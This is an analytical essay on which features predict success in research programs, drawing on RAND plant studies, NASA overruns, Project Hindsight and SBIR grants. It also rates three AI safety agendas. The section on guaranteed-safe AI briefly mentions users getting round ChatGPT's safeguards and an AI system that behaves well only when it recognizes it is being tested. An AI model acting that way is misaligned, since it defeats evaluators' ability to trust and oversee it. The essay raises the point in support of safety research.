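# Which Features of Ambitious Research Programs Predict Success, and How Three AI Safety Agendas Rate on Them

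## Research programs, success and the features that might predict it

A research program is a funded, multi-year effort by one or more teams toward a stated technical or scientific goal. Examples include the Apollo program, which aimed to land people on the Moon, and the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read the human DNA sequence. Some programs reach their goal, but many don't, and the money has usually been spent by the time anyone can tell. Economists, historians and managers of science have therefore looked for traits that successful programs share, hoping funders could spot them early. Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, face the same problem.

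A program delivers if it reaches the goal it stated at the start; useful by-products don't count. This standard is harsh, and harsher for open discovery, where nobody yet knows the governing principles, than for engineering, where they are known. But a looser standard would be close to useless, since almost any well-funded group of clever people produces something. Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), shows how the standard applies. The program, whose budget ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts at £59 million, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped that a successful demonstration would build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), program director Nora Ammann reported that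 AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and turned its demonstrations toward cybersecurity. These changes may well be right, but if the tools turn out to be excellent and nobody adopts a gatekeeper, the program will have produced something valuable without delivering what it promised in 2024.

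A feature is a property of the problem or of the organization that an observer can see before the outcome is known. The timing matters because funders have to decide before then. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe a grant as an upfront payment for results that nobody can fully specify in a contract. The funder can't ask for the money back, as a lender could, or wait to see who wins, as the sponsor of a prize can, so she has to judge the proposal, the team and the problem. Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because the same habits make a director look visionary if the program worked and stubborn if it failed. "Visionary leadership" therefore helps a funder only if someone can score it before the result is known.

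### Seven candidate features

Most explanations of why programs succeed come back to some mix of these:

- A well-defined goal. A tailor with a customer's measurements and a photograph of the jacket knows what to make. A tailor with a request for "something smart" has to guess.
- Mature science. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) cite in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.
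- Fast feedback. A cook who tastes the soup can fix it in the next minute. A forester who plants the wrong species may find out in twenty years.
- A clear success test. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could improve its film recommendations, and it measured improvement with one number, the typical size of the error in predicted ratings. Over 2,000 teams entered, as Azoulay and Li recount, and each knew what would count as progress.
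- Stable funding. If the bank stops a family's building loan when the roof is half on, the rain gets in and the builders take other jobs. Restarting costs more than the missing payments.
- Strong leadership. A head chef can taste a failing dish and take it off the menu the same evening. A kitchen in which every cook has a veto will probably keep serving it.
- Suitable organization. Moving a piano downstairs takes a few people and one voice giving orders. Finding a lost dog goes better if the neighbors spread out and each follow their own hunch.

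A funder can influence a program's money, leadership and organization. She mostly can't change the maturity of the science, and the problem often determines how quickly feedback arrives, though a good team can sometimes invent a faster test. The same list of features can therefore help her choose which programs to back and decide how to run them, but evidence that justifies one use doesn't always justify the other.

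### Kinds of evidence

The most common evidence is case comparison. A researcher picks a handful of programs, reads the records, interviews the people involved and tries to trace which decisions led to the result. Done well, this can show how a feature works, including who learned what, in which order, and what they changed because of it. It's much weaker at showing that the feature caused the result, since any two programs differ in dozens of ways. The choice of cases can also mislead. Azoulay and Li open with two successes, the leukemia drug Gleevec and the RSA method of encryption, and trace both to public grants for general inquiry that nobody had earmarked for a drug or a cipher. They go on to say that the same agencies supported many other projects that failed outright or brought only small gains. A study that covered only the successes would leave those projects out, and could make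 open-ended grants look more likely to produce breakthroughs than they are.

Regression across projects addresses the small number of cases by using data on hundreds or thousands of projects. It estimates how the outcome varies with a feature while holding the other recorded variables fixed. This can establish that a pattern is real and roughly how large it is, but it can't adjust for unrecorded variables. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of how many members of a scientific team act as "thought leaders", controls for several variables and still says that its regression doesn't support a causal reading.

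The study then uses matching to compare teams with similar recorded traits. Teams in which more than 80% of members were thought leaders had more scientific impact than similar teams with 20% or fewer (an estimate of 0.858, weakly significant). With cut-offs of 90% and 10%, the estimate was negative (−0.641) and not statistically significant. Because the estimate changes sign when the cut-offs move by ten points, it is weak evidence for any rule about how to staff a team.

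Why would a feature go along with success if it didn't cause it? Suppose that funders prefer to give stable money to strong teams, which seems likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that strong teams deliver 60% of the time and weak teams 20%, and that stable money makes no difference to either. Of 100 programs with stable money, 80 have strong teams and 20 weak ones, so 52 deliver. Of 100 programs without it, 20 have strong teams and 80 weak ones, so 28 deliver. Stable funding now "predicts" a 24-point advantage and causes none of it. In general:

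observed gap = effect of the feature on the programs that have it + gap that would exist if no program had it

A simple comparison can't separate the last term from the effect. Azoulay and Li make the same point about grants. If the rejected applicants were weaker to begin with, comparing them with the winners overstates the effect of the funding.

A feature that is merely a sign of a strong team can still help a funder choose among proposals, but giving a weak team ten years of secure money will not produce the 24 points. Long, unbroken funding may also be a result of success, since funders often renew a program because its early results look good. An observer can check in advance whether a program has a written funding commitment on the first day, but can't know until the end whether it had stable funding for ten years.

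Natural experiments come closer to identifying causes. *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by the economists David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, describes them as cases in which an institutional quirk or a force of nature sorts people into groups almost at random. Research funders create such an experiment when they set a pay line, the score below which applications get no money. Applicants just above and just below it have nearly the same scores, so a later difference between them probably comes from the grant. Howell used this method on the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms and found, as Azoulay and Li report, that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The estimate applies most directly to borderline applicants, and less to outstanding ones, whom investors might have backed anyway.

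Natural experiments vary a lot in quality. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) uses a 2012 rule change that widened eligibility for US National Science Foundation projects spanning several institutions. The study compares 2010–2011 with 2012–2013 across 41,458 papers funded by the foundation. Since every paper had that funding, there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without the new rule. The study's inference therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else important changed at the same time.

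In a randomized trial, researchers assign the feature by chance, so the groups don't differ systematically at the start. They can then attribute a later difference to the feature if it is larger than chance would be likely to produce. Funders tend to dislike the idea of a lottery that could give scarce money to weak applicants. As a compromise, Azoulay and Li suggest screening out applications below an acceptable standard, then drawing lots among the rest.

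Such trials are rare. Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, wrote that no policy of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, had ever been based on experimental evidence. For example, its New Innovator Award clearly paid for impressive projects, but without an experiment it's extremely hard to tell whether they would have found money elsewhere. Trials are rare partly because they are expensive. The standard NIH grant pays about $500,000 a year for four or five years, so giving one to a thousand randomly chosen applicants would cost at least $2 billion, and Myers says that some questions need thousands of participants. No academic can raise that much, but the NIH already spends such sums, and Myers thinks it lacks only the initiative to run the trials.

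Even many more trials would leave a gap in the evidence on large one-off programs, though. A trial could test whether longer grants change what a thousand biologists choose to work on, but there are too few programs like the Moon program to randomly assign strong directors to some of them. The strongest evidence on these features therefore comes mostly from ordinary grants to ordinary labs, while the evidence on large programs is mostly case comparison. Applying the grant evidence to large programs takes judgment that no statistical method can supply.

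### Citations, cost and schedule

Every one of these methods needs an outcome to compare, and the two most convenient outcomes are poor stand-ins for delivery.

The usual measure of success in academic science is citations, either the number of times later papers refer to a piece of work or the share of a program's papers that land in the most-cited 1%. Citations are easy to count, and Azoulay and Li note that they correlate with later breakthroughs and recommend them as a basic part of any evaluation. The results that funders really care about, such as longer lives for patients, take too long to arrive and are too hard to trace back to a grant. But citations measure the attention of other scientists. A program that fails to cure a disease, for example, can leave behind a laboratory technique that thousands of papers cite. Another program may build exactly the device its one military customer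 asked for and publish almost nothing.

Citations can also exaggerate what a program added. If a grant lets one scientist publish a few months before a rival with the same idea, her citation count jumps, but the field gets the idea only a few months sooner. Different citation measures can also rank the same teams differently. In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, teams with over 80% thought leaders came out ahead on impact but scored about five percentiles lower on disruptiveness, which measures whether later papers cite a work in place of the earlier work it built on. Deciding which teams did better therefore requires knowing what they were meant to achieve.

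People also respond to whatever the funder measures. Azoulay and Li mention China's policies to promote patenting, which seem to have led researchers to patent unimportant work. They discuss seven properties that Jaffe (1998) wanted in any measure of innovation, including resistance to manipulation and a stable link to what it represents. Most measures in use, and arguably all, lack at least one of these properties.

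Large engineering projects are usually judged on cost and schedule, meaning how far the final cost and finishing date differed from the estimates. These measures allow comparisons between a dam and a software system, which citations do not. But they reward keeping to the plan, which is easy if the estimates were padded or managers quietly drop the difficult parts. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027, and if it finishes on time and within its £59 million budget, it will score perfectly on both measures whether or not its gatekeeper works. The measures can also underrate a project that finishes years late at twice the estimated cost but does something nobody had done before.

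Neither cost and schedule measures nor citation counts adjust for how hard the goal was. A modest program that meets a modest target looks better on cost and schedule than an ambitious one that achieves most of its goal, and papers on a fashionable topic collect citations whether or not anyone reaches the goal. Finding out whether a program reached a hard goal requires comparing its results with what it promised.

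### Three AI safety agendas

Guaranteed-safe AI, whole-brain emulation and agent foundations differ enough in method and maturity that rating them on one scale is a fair test of the features.

Guaranteed-safe AI aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Supporters think testing alone can't give enough confidence, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognize when it is being tested and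 behave well only then.

Whole-brain emulation aims to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model in a simulated or robotic body. Matching the brain's outputs is not enough. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report its absence. The safety argument is that an AI whose architecture mirrors the human brain might be easier to align with human values. The report briefly mentions this as one motive alongside basic neuroscience and testing treatments.

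Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, decide and change themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* presents it as the basic theory that engineers would need to build reliably beneficial systems. Developing this theory is hard largely because a real agent is part of the world it acts on and has to reason about itself with a mind smaller than that world, while the usual models place the agent outside its environment (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). The research bears on safety because an AI agent's behavior depends on its goals and beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, asks for definitions of goals and beliefs that are precise enough to measure them in a real system, or to establish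 that the system has none.

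## Engineering delivery and open discovery

A feature that helps one program can harm another. Redesigning a bridge every month will probably make it late and over budget, but a chemist who sticks to her plan after a strange result may miss an important discovery. The difference is how well people understand the governing principles at the start. In engineering delivery they understand them well enough that the main risks are cost, time and getting the parts to work together, while in open discovery they may not even know which questions to ask. If these are two separate regimes, a funder has to know which one a program belongs to before she can make much use of the seven features.

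### Three rules for technological fixes

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson asked why research solves some social problems quickly and barely touches others. Hill, in a blog post called *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists their conditions for rapid progress:

1. The technology itself contains most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
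2. People can judge its effects by criteria that hardly anyone disputes.
3. Researchers are improving a standardized technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson's main example compares vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease. The nurse doesn't need to understand immunology, and vaccines work well even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" US health care system, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. A reading method provides much less of what is needed because its success also depends on the teacher, the class and the child, so a method that works in one school may fail in another.

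The second rule matters because many people have to cooperate. Parents, doctors, insurers and regulators can all see whether vaccinated children stop catching measles, so they can work together without agreeing on much else. Some people have opposed vaccines from the start, but the drop in cases is hard to dispute. By contrast, Sarewitz and Nelson say that no method of teaching reading has dominated for long, and that there is no convincing evidence of improvement even over a century. Supporters of phonics, which teaches children to match letters to sounds, would disagree, but the continuing dispute among educators tends to support the rule.

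On the third rule, vaccine researchers have had a working vaccine to improve for more than two centuries, since trial and error guided by folk wisdom produced the first one. Reading researchers are still trying to work out how children learn. They then have to pass on their findings through training, incentives and school policy, where a lot can go wrong.

Sarewitz wants funders to keep supporting research on problems that fail the rules, but to describe it honestly as a search for basic knowledge that may produce benefits only in the long term and may well fail. The rules therefore sort problems roughly into engineering delivery and open discovery, but they don't provide a way to create the first technical core.

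The result also depends on how someone frames the problem. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change and favored research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar panels have become much cheaper, while air capture remains expensive and tiny in scale. An air-capture machine passes the first rule if the problem is removing carbon dioxide, but a solar cell arguably passes all three if the problem is making cheap, clean electricity.

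### Turning the rules into a score

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, turn the three rules into a number. Experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, which gives p₁, p₂ and p₃. For a cautious funder the score, with equal weights, is:

F = [g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)]^(1/3), where g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The function g is S-shaped. It turns a rating of 0.2 into about 0.10, leaves 0.5 unchanged and raises 0.8 to about 0.90, so weak evidence earns little credit. A second function gives more credit for early signs and suits a funder who badly needs a solution. Both versions multiply the terms, so a technology with perfect marks on two rules and zero on the third scores zero, whereas a simple average would give it 0.67.

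Almudi and her co-authors first tested the score on nineteenth-century dyes, where the winner was already known. Synthetic dyes scored 0.90 and natural dyes 0.18. Their second case, large-scale energy storage, was still undecided. Of five technologies, only batteries reached the cautious funder's threshold of 0.5, while the eager funder would also back pumped hydropower. Batteries got only medium ratings because Almudi and her co-authors thought that batteries large enough for the job were physically unfeasible. Power companies have since installed gigawatts of grid batteries. The score ranked the right technology first, but no formula can correct for input ratings that are too pessimistic, as these were.

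The paper also concedes that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standardized core to improve. This is a problem for a score that rules out a project for a single zero, since a funder using it in Volta's day would have given him nothing. Scoring this way makes sense for a funder who needs a working product in ten years, but it would reject projects that a funder seeking discoveries like Volta's would want.

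### The case against fixed goals

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that nobody can direct discovery from the center. He compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They will finish soonest if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who gave all the orders would slow everyone down to the speed of his own thinking. Scientists coordinate similarly by publishing results and choosing their next problems in light of what others have found. Polanyi also expects them to answer to other scientists, who judge whether the work is plausible, original and important.

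He also thought practical benefits were too unpredictable to aim at. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC panel, and when someone asked what technical use the theory of relativity might have, neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story only partly supports him, because although free inquiry had supplied the principles, a tightly directed program, the Manhattan Project, used them to build the bomb.

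Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two computer scientists, reached a similar view by studying search algorithms and set it out in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). In their best-known experiment, simulated robots try to find the exit of a maze. An ordinary algorithm creates many slightly different robot controllers, keeps those whose robots finish nearest the exit, and varies them again. If a dead end lies close to the exit, the search gets stuck there, because leaving it first takes the robots further from the exit. Novelty search instead ignores the exit and keeps the controllers that take a robot somewhere new. In a hard maze, it found the exit far more often.

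Stanley and Lehman think ambitious research resembles the hard maze, because the steps that lead to a great invention usually look nothing like it. The people who developed vacuum tubes weren't trying to build a computer, and someone who wanted a computer at the time would have had little reason to study vacuum tubes. A funder who rewards apparent progress toward a distant goal may therefore lead researchers into a dead end. Stanley and Lehman accept that setting objectives works well when the goal is modest and people can already see the next steps.

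Probably only part of this carries over to laboratories. A simulated run takes almost no time, so novelty search can try thousands that lead nowhere, while a biology lab may get ten serious attempts in a decade. A maze is also small enough that a robot that keeps trying new places will eventually find the exit, whereas the supply of new but pointless experiments is practically endless. Stanley and Lehman would reply that scientists follow what interests them and don't pick novelties at random. That's reasonable, but the argument then depends on scientists' taste, which the maze experiment didn't test.

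The ordinary algorithm is also an unusually weak baseline because it uses only the distance to the exit. A researcher who hits a wall can recognize it and turn back while still aiming for the exit. So the experiment supports a warning about milestones more than a case against goals. If nobody knows the route, a funder shouldn't pay people for appearing close to the end.

### Tracing inventions back to their origins

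In the 1960s two US agencies studied historical cases to find out how much useful technology comes from directed research. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969. Teams of specialists identified what technology was new in 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, and traced it back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet a specific system requirement. Only a handful came from undirected basic research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

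The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) responded to Hindsight's early results with contrary evidence. It traced the histories of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). All five originated in "nonmission" research, which is done for knowledge without regard to its use. About 70% of the events in these histories were research of this kind.

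Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight covered only work after the Second World War, so its window was about 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than half a century before their first commercial use. In TRACES, 70% of the nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If we assume, for simplicity, that 70 of 100 events are nonmission and the other 30 are mission-oriented, a 20-year window would keep 21 of the first group and about 19 of the second. The shorter window alone would reduce nonmission research from 70% of the total to about 53%.

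The window can't fully explain the difference, because 53% is still far more than the handful Hindsight found. The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight studied improved versions of existing kinds of military equipment, while TRACES studied new things, which are likely to be closer to their scientific origins. The agencies also classified events differently, and each reached the conclusion that suited its own budget. Simple counts also leave out differences in importance, since the transistor counts as a few events among hundreds.

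The two results are compatible if undirected research mostly supplies principles decades ahead and directed work uses them to build particular devices. Hindsight's figures on delay also suggest this, since basic research on an assigned problem reached a weapon system after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself doubted that people who only wanted a smaller amplifier and knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. But both studies worked backward from technology that had come into use, so neither shows the odds that a new project of either kind will succeed.

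Polanyi's faith in scientific opinion also looks less secure in hindsight. Many important scientific contributions came from people whom their contemporaries didn't recognize as experts. In the sample the office examined, researchers disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually proved useful, and those who succeeded broke away from their peers and found new funding.

The same study offers some direct evidence that a helpful feature can become harmful. Under a fixed-price contract, a company promises a result for a set sum, which works well if it knows how to produce the result. But about 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II, occurred after development had started. The office judged this pattern incompatible with fixed-price development, presumably because a company can't reliably price something that hasn't been invented yet. The Navy's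 Mark 56 and 57 mines went through a separate prototype stage first, and their events were spread much more evenly. The office recommended more prototype work of this kind before fixed-price production.

### Discovery and invention in one project

Some projects produce both new science and new technology. The US Department of Energy sharply separates basic and applied research in its organization, but one branch, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), seemed able to combine them. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) compared the early results of nearly 4,000 awards that the department made from 2010 to 2015. ARPA-E awards were significantly more likely than similar awards elsewhere in the department to produce both a publication and a patent. In the working-paper version, the odds were at least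 five times as high. Because odds differ from probabilities, if 10% of ordinary awards produced both, five times the odds would mean about 36% of ARPA-E awards did, not 50%.

This is good evidence against dividing projects into those that produce knowledge and those that produce inventions. It's weaker evidence against the two regimes, which differ in what people know at the start. A team can publish and patent whether it is applying familiar principles or looking for new ones. ARPA-E may also have picked projects that were likely to yield both papers and patents, and a patented invention may still be far from a working power plant. Still, a funder can't tell a project's regime from the label "basic" or "applied".

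### A test for placing a program

It makes more sense to place the parts of a program than the whole. A funder can list the parts that the program can't succeed without and ask four questions about each:

1. Has anyone shown, at least on a small scale, that the proposed mechanism produces the effect?
2. Would a skeptic and a supporter accept the same measurement as proof that the part works?
3. Does a working version exist, however poor, that other teams can reproduce and improve?
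4. Have engineers already built something close enough that the plan needs no large extrapolation?

A part counts as engineering delivery if the answer to all four questions is yes. If any answer is no or "probably", it counts as open discovery for now. The first three questions adapt Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, and the fourth comes from a finding in Project HINDSIGHT. The Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft all went into development after someone had assured the Pentagon that the necessary knowledge was available. The assurances were wrong, largely because designers had extrapolated too optimistically from what they had built before. The funder should therefore ask to see the earlier device, and ideally have someone outside the team answer the questions.

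An HIV vaccine program shows why it matters which parts of a program are engineering and which are open discovery. Companies know how to fill vials and ship them cold, doctors know how to run trials, and almost everyone would accept fewer infections as success. But after decades of work, researchers still can't reliably produce an immune response that protects people, so designing the active ingredient is open discovery. To use invented numbers, if manufacturing and trials each have a 90% chance of success, the ingredient has a 10% chance, and the three are independent, the whole program has about an 8% chance. Even if manufacturing and trials were certain to succeed, that would rise only to 10%.

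Once there is something to manufacture, the funder can give the factory a specification, a deadline and a fixed price. The same terms would do little to help the search for an ingredient, and could tie it to the first plausible candidate. She should also repeat the test at each major funding decision, because parts of a program can move between discovery and engineering. For example, dye-makers relied on largely blind trial and error for centuries. Once chemists had worked out the molecular structure of dyes, industrial laboratories could improve them systematically within a few decades.

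## How well the goal is defined at the start

Once part of a program counts as engineering delivery, somebody has to decide exactly what to build. Managers of large projects call this work front-end definition, and they do it before committing the main money. For something like a chemical plant it has five parts:

- Scope: what the plant will make, and how much of it.
- Site: the soil, water, neighboring facilities and regulations at the place where it will stand.
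- Design: the layout, the flows of material and energy, and the main pieces of equipment.
- Risks: the steps that nobody has yet run at full size.
- Execution plan: who will build what, in which order and at what cost.

A gap costs least to fix at this stage. Suppose nobody notices that the raw material contains a corrosive impurity. During definition, engineers can fix this by adding a clean-up unit to a drawing. During detailed engineering, adding the unit changes the flows through the rest of the plant, so they may have to resize equipment they have already specified. After construction, there may be no room for the unit, and the company pays its operators while the finished plant stands idle. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) note in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* that design errors rarely delay construction, because they usually stay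 hidden until start-up.

Gaps also make the budget too low. An estimator leaves out any item that nobody has told him about. If the company hasn't chosen a site, he assumes one, which tends to be flat, dry and close to a railway (Merrow and colleagues call this the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome"). If he can choose between several assumptions, he may well choose the one that gives the lowest estimate, particularly if his boss wants the project to go ahead.

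### The RAND study of pioneer plants

Merrow, Phillips and Myers worked at RAND, a US research organization. The Department of Energy wanted to know why first-of-a-kind energy plants kept costing more than expected. Companies had completed too few of these plants to analyze, so the team collected data on 44 broadly similar plants from 34 firms, mostly in chemicals, oil and minerals. The average plant cost $175 million in 1980 dollars.

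The team had 106 usable cost estimates from 40 of the plants. They first removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and deliberate changes in what the plant would produce. They then divided each estimate by the final cost, so 50% means that the plant cost twice as much as estimated. The earliest estimates still averaged only 49% of the final cost. Estimates from the end of the definition stage averaged 78%, and those from the end of engineering 93%. Outside factors such as inflation and regulation, which managers liked to blame, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

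Merrow and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the ratio from features of the plant and of the estimate:

| Variable | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Starting value | 1.12196 |
| New technology | Percentage of the estimated cost in technology that nobody has used commercially | −0.00297 |
| Impurities | Trouble with impurities during development, from 0 (none) to 5 (major) | −0.02125 |
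| Complexity | Number of linked process steps | −0.01137 |
| Inclusiveness | Percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial supplies and staff costs before opening | +0.00111 |
| Project definition, process past R&D | Score from 2 (full definition) to 8 (none) | −0.04011 |
| Project definition, process still in R&D | The same score | −0.06361 |

Only one of the last two rows applies to any given estimate. The definition score is the sum of two ratings, each from 1 to 4, and a higher score means a less clearly defined project. The first rating covers how much engineering the company has finished. The second is the average of four ratings for how well the company knows the site: the arrangement of the units, the soil and groundwater, the environmental requirements, and the health and safety requirements.

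Take two plants with the same technical features. Each has 30% of its cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 2, six process steps and an estimate that covers one of the three extra items. Both processes have left R&D. The first plant has a definition score of 3 and the second a score of 7:

Well defined: 1.122 − 0.089 − 0.043 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.120 ≈ 0.84

Poorly defined: 1.122 − 0.089 − 0.043 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.281 ≈ 0.68

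If both estimates are $100 million, the formula predicts final costs of about $119 million and $147 million. If the second plant's process were still in R&D, its ratio would fall to 0.51 and its predicted cost would rise to about $195 million. Vague plans and unproven technology together raise costs by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The formula predicts how wrong an estimate is, not how much a plant costs, so it doesn't show that poor definition wasted $28 million. Both plants might end up costing $147 million, with the first company having budgeted $124 million and the second $100 million.

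The formula fits very well, explaining 83% of the variation in the ratio and predicting 83% of the estimates to within ten percentage points. These figures probably overstate the fit a little, because the team tried many combinations of variables and measured the fit on the same plants. The three "inclusiveness" items, for example, came from a checklist of more than twenty, and none of the others helped. The site ratings also rise and fall together so closely that swapping them made very little difference, so the result doesn't prove that soil surveys in particular matter. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to apply the equations to a new plant, though Merrow and colleagues had advised firms to fit a similar equation to their own past projects.

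Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 produced less than 85% of their design capacity in the second half-year after start-up, and almost a quarter produced less than half. How much new technology a plant used and whether it handled solid materials best explained its production. These mattered more than how well the project had been defined, though definition mattered a lot for predicting cost.

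### Bigger projects and space missions

The link between vague plans and bad estimates extends beyond chemical plants. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, had already named the degree of definition, changes of scope and technical novelty as among the main sources of error across every type of system they examined. Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden (1988), in *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects*, studied 52 civilian projects that cost from $500 million to over $10 billion.

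Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consulting firm that sells assessments of how well companies have prepared their projects. An IPA study of 14 very large oil and gas developments, reported in Offshore's *Mega-field developments require special tactics, risk management*, drew on a database of more than 700 field developments, with interviews of the project teams. But IPA gathers these data in the course of its regular evaluations, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that early preparation helps projects succeed. The conclusion may still be right, but a funder should give it less weight than the same result from someone with nothing to sell, at least until outsiders can check the records.

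NASA is a more public but messier test case. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) brought together ten earlier studies and analyses, whose figures for average cost growth ranged from 23% to 77%. An appendix lists a recommendation from this earlier work to put more time and money into the first two phases of a mission, when teams settle the concept and preliminary design.

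This advice is hard to test by comparing the share of its budget that each mission spent on definition with its later overrun, because the comparison is partly circular. A mission that spends longer on definition usually sets its official budget later, when its managers know more, so it will show a smaller overrun even if the extra work saved nothing. The Chandra X-ray telescope shows how much the starting point can matter. One study put its cost growth at 5%, counting from the start of preliminary design. Another put it at 194%, counting from its first appearance in NASA's budget, though that study came out before NASA cut the telescope's capabilities to save money.

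A few missions also account for most of the cost overruns, so one or two missions could create or destroy a correlation between early spending and overruns. In a set of 40 missions, 11 caused 80% of the cost growth. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), an annual review by the US Congress's auditors, reports that NASA's major projects in development have overrun by nearly $4.7 billion in total, and that the Orion crew capsule accounts for almost three-quarters of that.

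### Are easy projects just easier to define?

A company that has built the same plant twice already knows the layout, equipment and price, so it can define a third in a few weeks. It will probably finish close to budget, but mostly because of that experience rather than the definition work.

The RAND regression addresses part of this problem, because the definition score still matters when new technology, impurities and complexity are held fixed. But the team could not put a dollar figure on poor management, and the management traits they recorded were too weakly related to the outcome to use. This matters because a firm that surveys the soil before it writes a budget is probably careful with its contractors too. The firms also rated their early planning after the plants had been built and started up, so the raters may have known how the budget turned out.

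A bigger limitation is that many of the 106 estimates describe the same plant at different times. An estimator with finished drawings and firm bids from suppliers is bound to be more accurate than he was two years earlier. The estimates are therefore good evidence that information improves accuracy, but much weaker evidence that a company can make a plant cheaper, or make it work, by paying to define it more fully.

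However, the study may miss the greatest benefit of defining a project properly, which is that managers can drop projects that looked good but have fatal problems. The sample includes only plants that companies went on to build. Approving a full engineering design usually commits a company to building the plant, since the design alone can cost 10% or more of the total, so finding a fatal problem just before that point saves a lot of money.

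Defining the goal well at the start probably causes better decisions in engineering delivery, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The mechanism is easy to understand, and the pattern holds after controlling for the most obvious kinds of difficulty. For open-ended discovery, the best evidence suggests the opposite.

### The Air Force's open calls

The US Air Force gives grants to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. Traditionally, it described in great detail the technology it wanted, such as a durable, affordable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The two kinds of competition ran at the same time and used the same review process.

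In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) used this overlap to compare open and conventional competitions. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and the available budget determined the cutoff. As in Howell's earlier work on Department of Energy grants, the researchers compared winners with losers around the cutoff. They did this separately for each type of competition, so a difference in average applicant quality wouldn't by itself produce a difference in the estimated effects of winning. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied from 2017 to 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

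The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
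| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

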